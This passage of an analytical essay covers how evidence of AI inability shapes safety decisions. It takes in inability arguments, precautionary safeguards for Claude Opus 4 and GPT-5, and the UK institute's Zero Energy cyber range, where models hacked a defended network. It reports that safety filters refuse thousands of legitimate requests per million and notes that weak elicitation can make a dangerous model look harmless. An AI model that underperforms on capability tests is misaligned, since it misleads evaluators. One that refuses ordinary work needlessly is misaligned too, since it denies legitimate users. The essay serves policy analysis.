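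Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a more developed argument for restraint in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and expected it to transform the economy over decades because organisations take a long time to change how they work. Little of their argument depends on AI failing at particular tasks. They did firmly predict one limit, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. The recent success of AI programs in a forecasting contest is evidence against that prediction, but does not settle the question.

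They base their policy advice on the slow pace they expect. They prefer making society more resilient to restricting who may have the technology, because they think people will have time to notice problems and correct them. If AI abilities spread faster than they expect, that advice loses much of its support, at least for harms that one person with a computer can cause.

Disappointment with an AI model can quickly become a political argument, as it did after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users had expected a large advance and didn't see one. Within days, David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong".

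Measurements of GPT-5 didn't match its reception. METR estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about two hours and 17 minutes, up from about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released four months earlier. Sacks had some evidence against the fastest scenarios, since progress hadn't sped up sharply, but it had continued at roughly its earlier pace. The reception gave White House officials a new argument for removing restrictions on AI, but it probably didn't change policy, because the administration had been removing them since January.

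### Safe because it can't

Negative findings have a more direct influence on decisions about releasing models. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. In November 2024 the AI Security Institute published a template for such *inability arguments*, which explained how to show that a system can't carry out dangerous hacking. In outline, the reasoning goes like this:

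1. To cause the harm, someone using the model would need its help with a certain difficult task.
2. The test is no harder than that task.
3. The model fails the test, even though the testers have tried hard to bring out its best performance.
4. So the model can't give the help that the harm requires.

The second step explains why testers who want to demonstrate safety often use simplified tasks. If a model can't break into a network that nobody defends, it almost certainly can't break into a defended one. Success on the easy task proves much less, because the real task may still be too hard for the model. The third step depends on *elicitation*, and a test with too small a budget can make a dangerous model look harmless.

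An inability argument also holds only for a limited time. Suppose a model can manage hacking tasks that take an expert two hours, and serious harm begins at 20-hour tasks. Task length must then grow tenfold, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, which would make the margin last about 27 months. In February 2026 the institute revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which reduces the margin to about 16 months. Newer models then exceeded the revised projection too.

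### When nobody can rule the ability out

In 2025 the leading developers began to take precautions without proof that a model was dangerous. Anthropic's rules required stronger protections, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it hadn't determined that the model could do this, but it applied the protections because it couldn't clearly rule the ability out. It had been able to rule it out for every earlier model.

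In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had Anthropic's model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The trial tested only written plans, so it couldn't establish what the model would enable someone to do in practice. The result was one reason Anthropic added filters that block dangerous answers and tightened security against theft of the model.

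In July 2025, OpenAI similarly decided to treat its new ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. A month later it gave the same rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5 and took precautions in case the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Officials were citing GPT-5 at the time as proof that fears about AI were exaggerated.

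These decisions reversed the burden of proof. Earlier, someone had to show that a model was dangerous, and now the developer had to show that it was not. A simple calculation explains why this can be sensible. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability, *H* the expected harm that precautions would prevent if it does, and *C* their cost. Precautions are worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

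If precautions cost $20 million and would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm, they are worth taking whenever the probability *p* that they are needed is above 1 percent. A single failed test seldom lowers *p* that far, since even a fairly reliable test can leave it at about 5 percent.

The weak point is *H*, because nobody has good data on how often a helpful model would turn a would-be attacker into a successful one, and a large enough guess can justify almost any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. This objection is weaker for hacking, where testers can at least measure a model's ability directly.

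### Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, and it followed many practices that experts recommend. On 1 December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

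Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If a developer had argued that GPT-5.6 Sol was safe because it couldn't break into a well-protected network, these results would have supported the claim, but the same argument would have been wrong about OpenAI's next models.

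Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network during the test and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also turned off the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with attacks. The results therefore don't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company.

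Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can hardly cite the model's limits as evidence that it is safe. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the top level in its framework, so it has to argue that its safeguards will prevent people from using that ability. This claim requires a different kind of test, in which experts try to get around the safeguards.

### What needless precautions cost

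Samuel wrote in 1981 that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. This was a reasonable judgement about the computers of the 1960s and 1970s. A government that had restricted computers in 1960 because of Wiener's article would have given up large benefits to prevent harms that those machines were mostly too weak to cause.

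OpenAI may have made this mistake on a small scale with GPT-2. In February 2019 it withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it to produce convincing fake text in bulk. It released the model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, and OpenAI intended it partly as practice for more dangerous models. But many researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger for publicity, which made later warnings easier to dismiss.

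Filters block some legitimate requests and use extra computing for as long as they run. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a prototype of the kind of filter it later used for ASL-3 raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by about 24 percent. The increase in refusals amounts to 3,800 per million requests, and most of the people refused are probably students, doctors or biologists with legitimate questions. If the model could never have helped anyone make a weapon, the added refusals and computing bring no benefit.

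Restricting AI models' hacking abilities can reduce security, because the people who repair software need to find the same flaws as the people who attack it. The AI Security Institute has worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI. A filter that can't distinguish defenders from attackers will block a hospital's security team as well as criminals, who may have another model to use.
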